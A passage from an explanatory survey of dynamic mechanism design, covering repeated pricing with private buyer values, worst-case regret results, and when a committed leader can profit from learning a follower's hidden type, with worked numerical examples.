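That effect can persist even when values change. In one of their examples, bidders learn what an item is worth to them by winning it, as an advertiser might learn how profitable its clicks are. Each win moves the bidder's estimate up or down at random. A bidder who starts 0.1 higher therefore expects to stay 0.1 higher, and the impulse response is 1 in every round. The best mechanism gives each bidder a permanent handicap based on their first report. With a single bidder who keeps winning, the information rent from that first report grows in proportion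 to the number of rounds, much as it does with a fixed value.

Pavan and colleagues also warn that their method can fail if values usually stay the same but occasionally change completely. Their formula may then hold back sales only when the new value exactly equals the old one, so a buyer could avoid the restriction by reporting a slightly different value. Battaglini's two-value model does not have this problem.

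### When only the buyer knows the distribution

An advance fee works only if the seller knows what the goods will be worth to the buyer on average. Suppose the seller asks for 499.5, but the buyer's values are evenly spread between 0 and 0.6. The later units are worth about 300 in total, so the buyer refuses. If the seller responds to refusals by lowering the fee, buyers with higher average values will refuse too. The buyer's private information is now their average value, which doesn't change from round to round.

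*Robust Pricing in Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Deng, Lahaie and Mirrokni, 2019) identifies the same weakness in mechanisms that link auctions over time. These mechanisms rely on exact knowledge of the distributions of present and future values, so they are hard to use while the seller is still learning.

Balseiro, Kim and Russo (2021), in *On the Futility of Dynamics in Robust Mechanism Design*, prove a general result for this situation. They study a principal, such as a seller, who deals repeatedly with an agent, such as a buyer, under these assumptions:

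- In each round, the agent privately observes a new draw from a distribution that stays the same throughout.
- The agent knows this distribution, but the principal doesn't.
- The principal commits to a mechanism in advance, and the agent maximises their total payoff over all rounds.
- The principal wants to minimise its largest possible regret, compared with what it could earn if it knew the distribution.

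For a broad class of games, they find that the principal should ignore the past. If an optimal mechanism exists, it repeats the best one-round mechanism in every round. The smallest possible worst-case regret over T rounds is T times the smallest possible for one round.

For a single good with values between 0 and 1, this regret is T/e, the same as for a fixed value. The seller can't guarantee less, because the unknown distribution might put all its weight on one value, which is the fixed-value case. The seller can guarantee T/e for any distribution by drawing a new price each round from Bergemann and Schlag's price distribution, which loses at most 1/e on average at every value.

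The result means that no rule can use past reports to improve the guarantee that covers all distributions, but it doesn't rule out learning against some of them. The result also depends on the buyer knowing more than the seller. If neither side knew the distribution and both had the same beliefs about it, the seller could again charge in advance for the expected value of the later units.

The theorem covers a class of games that includes selling several goods, employing an agent with hidden information, and allocating a resource without money, so the worst-case impossibility is not special to posted prices. But Balseiro and colleagues also construct games outside this class in which a mechanism that uses the past does better than any mechanism that ignores it.

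### Learning a follower's hidden type

Albert and colleagues, who call pricing an anomaly, study average payoffs in games between a leader that commits to a strategy and an equally patient follower. The follower has a hidden type that never changes, and the leader knows the probability of each type. They say the leader learns effectively if it treats types differently based on their past actions and earns more than it would by repeating its best fixed strategy.

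Suppose a ranger divides patrols between the north and south of a park. Under the ranger's best fixed division, some poachers strictly prefer to hunt in the north and others in the south. If the ranger knew that a poacher preferred the north, a different division would work better. The ranger can keep the original division until the last round, then change it based on where the poacher has been hunting. A poacher who hides this preference loses something in every round spent in the area they like less and can gain only in the last round, so hiding it isn't worthwhile in a long enough game.

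Albert and colleagues find that effective learning is possible whenever some group of types meets two requirements. First, when the leader plays its best fixed strategy, no action that is best for a type in the group is also best for a type outside it. Second, the leader would prefer a different strategy if it faced this group alone.

Their proof changes the leader's strategy only in the last round, so the leader's gain doesn't grow with the length of the game. A short calculation shows that the leader can do better. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each misleading action lowers the follower's payoff by at least c. The leader infers the follower's type from the majority of its actions in the first T − k rounds and uses that knowledge in the last k. To change the majority, the follower must give up at least c·(T − k)/2, and it can gain at most k in return. With c = 0.1, the leader can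 safely use its knowledge in almost 5% of all rounds. Its total gain then grows in proportion to T, although it may still earn much less than a leader who knew the type from the start.

### Why pricing fails the condition

When a seller faces a finite list of possible buyer values, its best fixed price equals one of them, because at any price between two values it could charge more without losing a sale. A buyer whose value equals that price gains nothing by buying, so they can imitate buyers with lower values without losing anything. In the calculation above, c is therefore zero, and the leader can't safely use anything it has learned.

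Albert and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer whose value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller cut the price to 35 after a refusal, a buyer with a value of 96 would refuse the first offer, lose nothing, and gain 61 in every later round. By the equal-patience theorem, no rule based on past answers can earn more than 32 per round on average.

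In the paper's next version of the example, the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller may choose among these prices at random, and the buyer decides whether to buy before seeing which one comes up. The best fixed strategy is to charge 22 with probability 2/3 and 61 with probability 1/3. The average price is then 35, so buyers with values of 35 and 96 accept, and the seller earns 23 1/3 per round.

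In a two-round game, the seller can do better by charging 61 first. The seller then keeps the price at 61 if the buyer accepts and switches to the random price that averages 35 if the buyer refuses.

| Buyer's value | Best response | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Refuses twice | 0 |
| 35 | Refuses, then accepts | 35 |
| 96 | Accepts twice | 122 |

The buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 by accepting twice and only 61 by waiting for the lower price. The seller earns 157/3 in total, or 26 1/6 per round, which is more than 23 1/3 but less than the 32 it could earn by charging 96.

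The improvement comes from the buyer with a value of 96, who gets one more unit than the buyer with a value of 35 and pays 87 more. The seller can't post a price of 87, but it can charge 87 for the extra unit by making the second-round price depend on the buyer's first answer. The result is a mixture of fixed prices, as in the proof of the equal-patience theorem. A fixed price of 35 would earn 23 1/3 per round and a fixed price of 87 would earn 29. The seller earns the average of the two, 26 1/6. In a longer game, the seller can charge 61 for about 43% of the rounds before offering the lower price. The extra units then cost 96 each, and revenue rises to about 27.0 per round.

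### What other games offer that pricing does not

In some games, a leader can gain by basing its strategy on history even if it already knows the follower's type. Albert and colleagues give a two-round example in which one type of follower would lose 1 by cooperating in the first round, while the leader would gain 2. The leader can reward the follower for cooperating by playing a second-round strategy that gives the follower 1 more and the leader 0.5 less. Against this type, the leader gains 1.5 overall and the follower is no worse off.

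Payments offer no such opportunity when the buyer and seller are equally patient. If the buyer pays 1 more now and 1 less later, neither side gains. Moving payments between rounds can't create value, and the seller can't profitably reward the buyer for revealing information.

In the example, the leader earns 5 3/8 per round on average. Its best fixed strategy would earn 5 1/6, and so would knowing the type and using the best fixed strategy against each. The improvement therefore shows that reacting to history can be valuable, but not that learning the type is valuable in itself. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that both learning and commitment contribute to the improvement.

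Their sufficient condition avoids this ambiguity, because the leader gains by adjusting its strategy to a group it has identified. To find out how often the condition holds, they draw the follower's payoffs at random, independently for each type. They assume that no action is systematically better for the follower and that the leader has no action that is always at least as good as the others. The probability that the condition fails is then at most of order 1/n, where n is the number of types and the numbers of actions are fixed. When there are many types, they are unlikely to all respond to the leader's strategy in the same way.

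They also checked 100 random games for each of several sizes. In games with five leader actions, the condition held this often:

| Follower's actions | Two types | Five types |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 71 |
| 10 | 56 | 94 |
| 15 | 73 | 98 |

These counts may understate how often learning helps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the pricing game with prices of 22, 40 and 61 does not meet the condition, but the seller can still gain by reacting to past answers.

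### Is pricing really an anomaly?

Albert and colleagues' results support the view that pricing is an anomaly among games with random payoffs. They don't contradict the futility theorem, even though Albert and colleagues say their games meet its assumptions. The results are compatible because Balseiro and colleagues judge a mechanism by its worst case, while Albert and colleagues average over types whose probabilities the leader knows. A policy can raise the average by earning more from common types and less from rare ones, without improving the worst case.

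Pricing with a fixed value is unusual because learning fails both in the worst case and on average. In many other games it may fail only in the worst case.

Effective learning is also weaker than no-regret learning. A leader learns effectively even if it beats the best fixed strategy only by a small amount in the last round, and Albert and colleagues' theorem for random games proves only that much.

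How unusual pricing is also depends on which games one counts. In games with random payoffs, it is rare for every type of follower to rank the leader's options in the same order and for the leader to prefer the opposite order. This conflict is common in trade, since every buyer wants a lower price and every seller wants a higher one. The regulator in Baron and Besanko's model faces a similar conflict with a firm that wants to be paid as if its costs were high.
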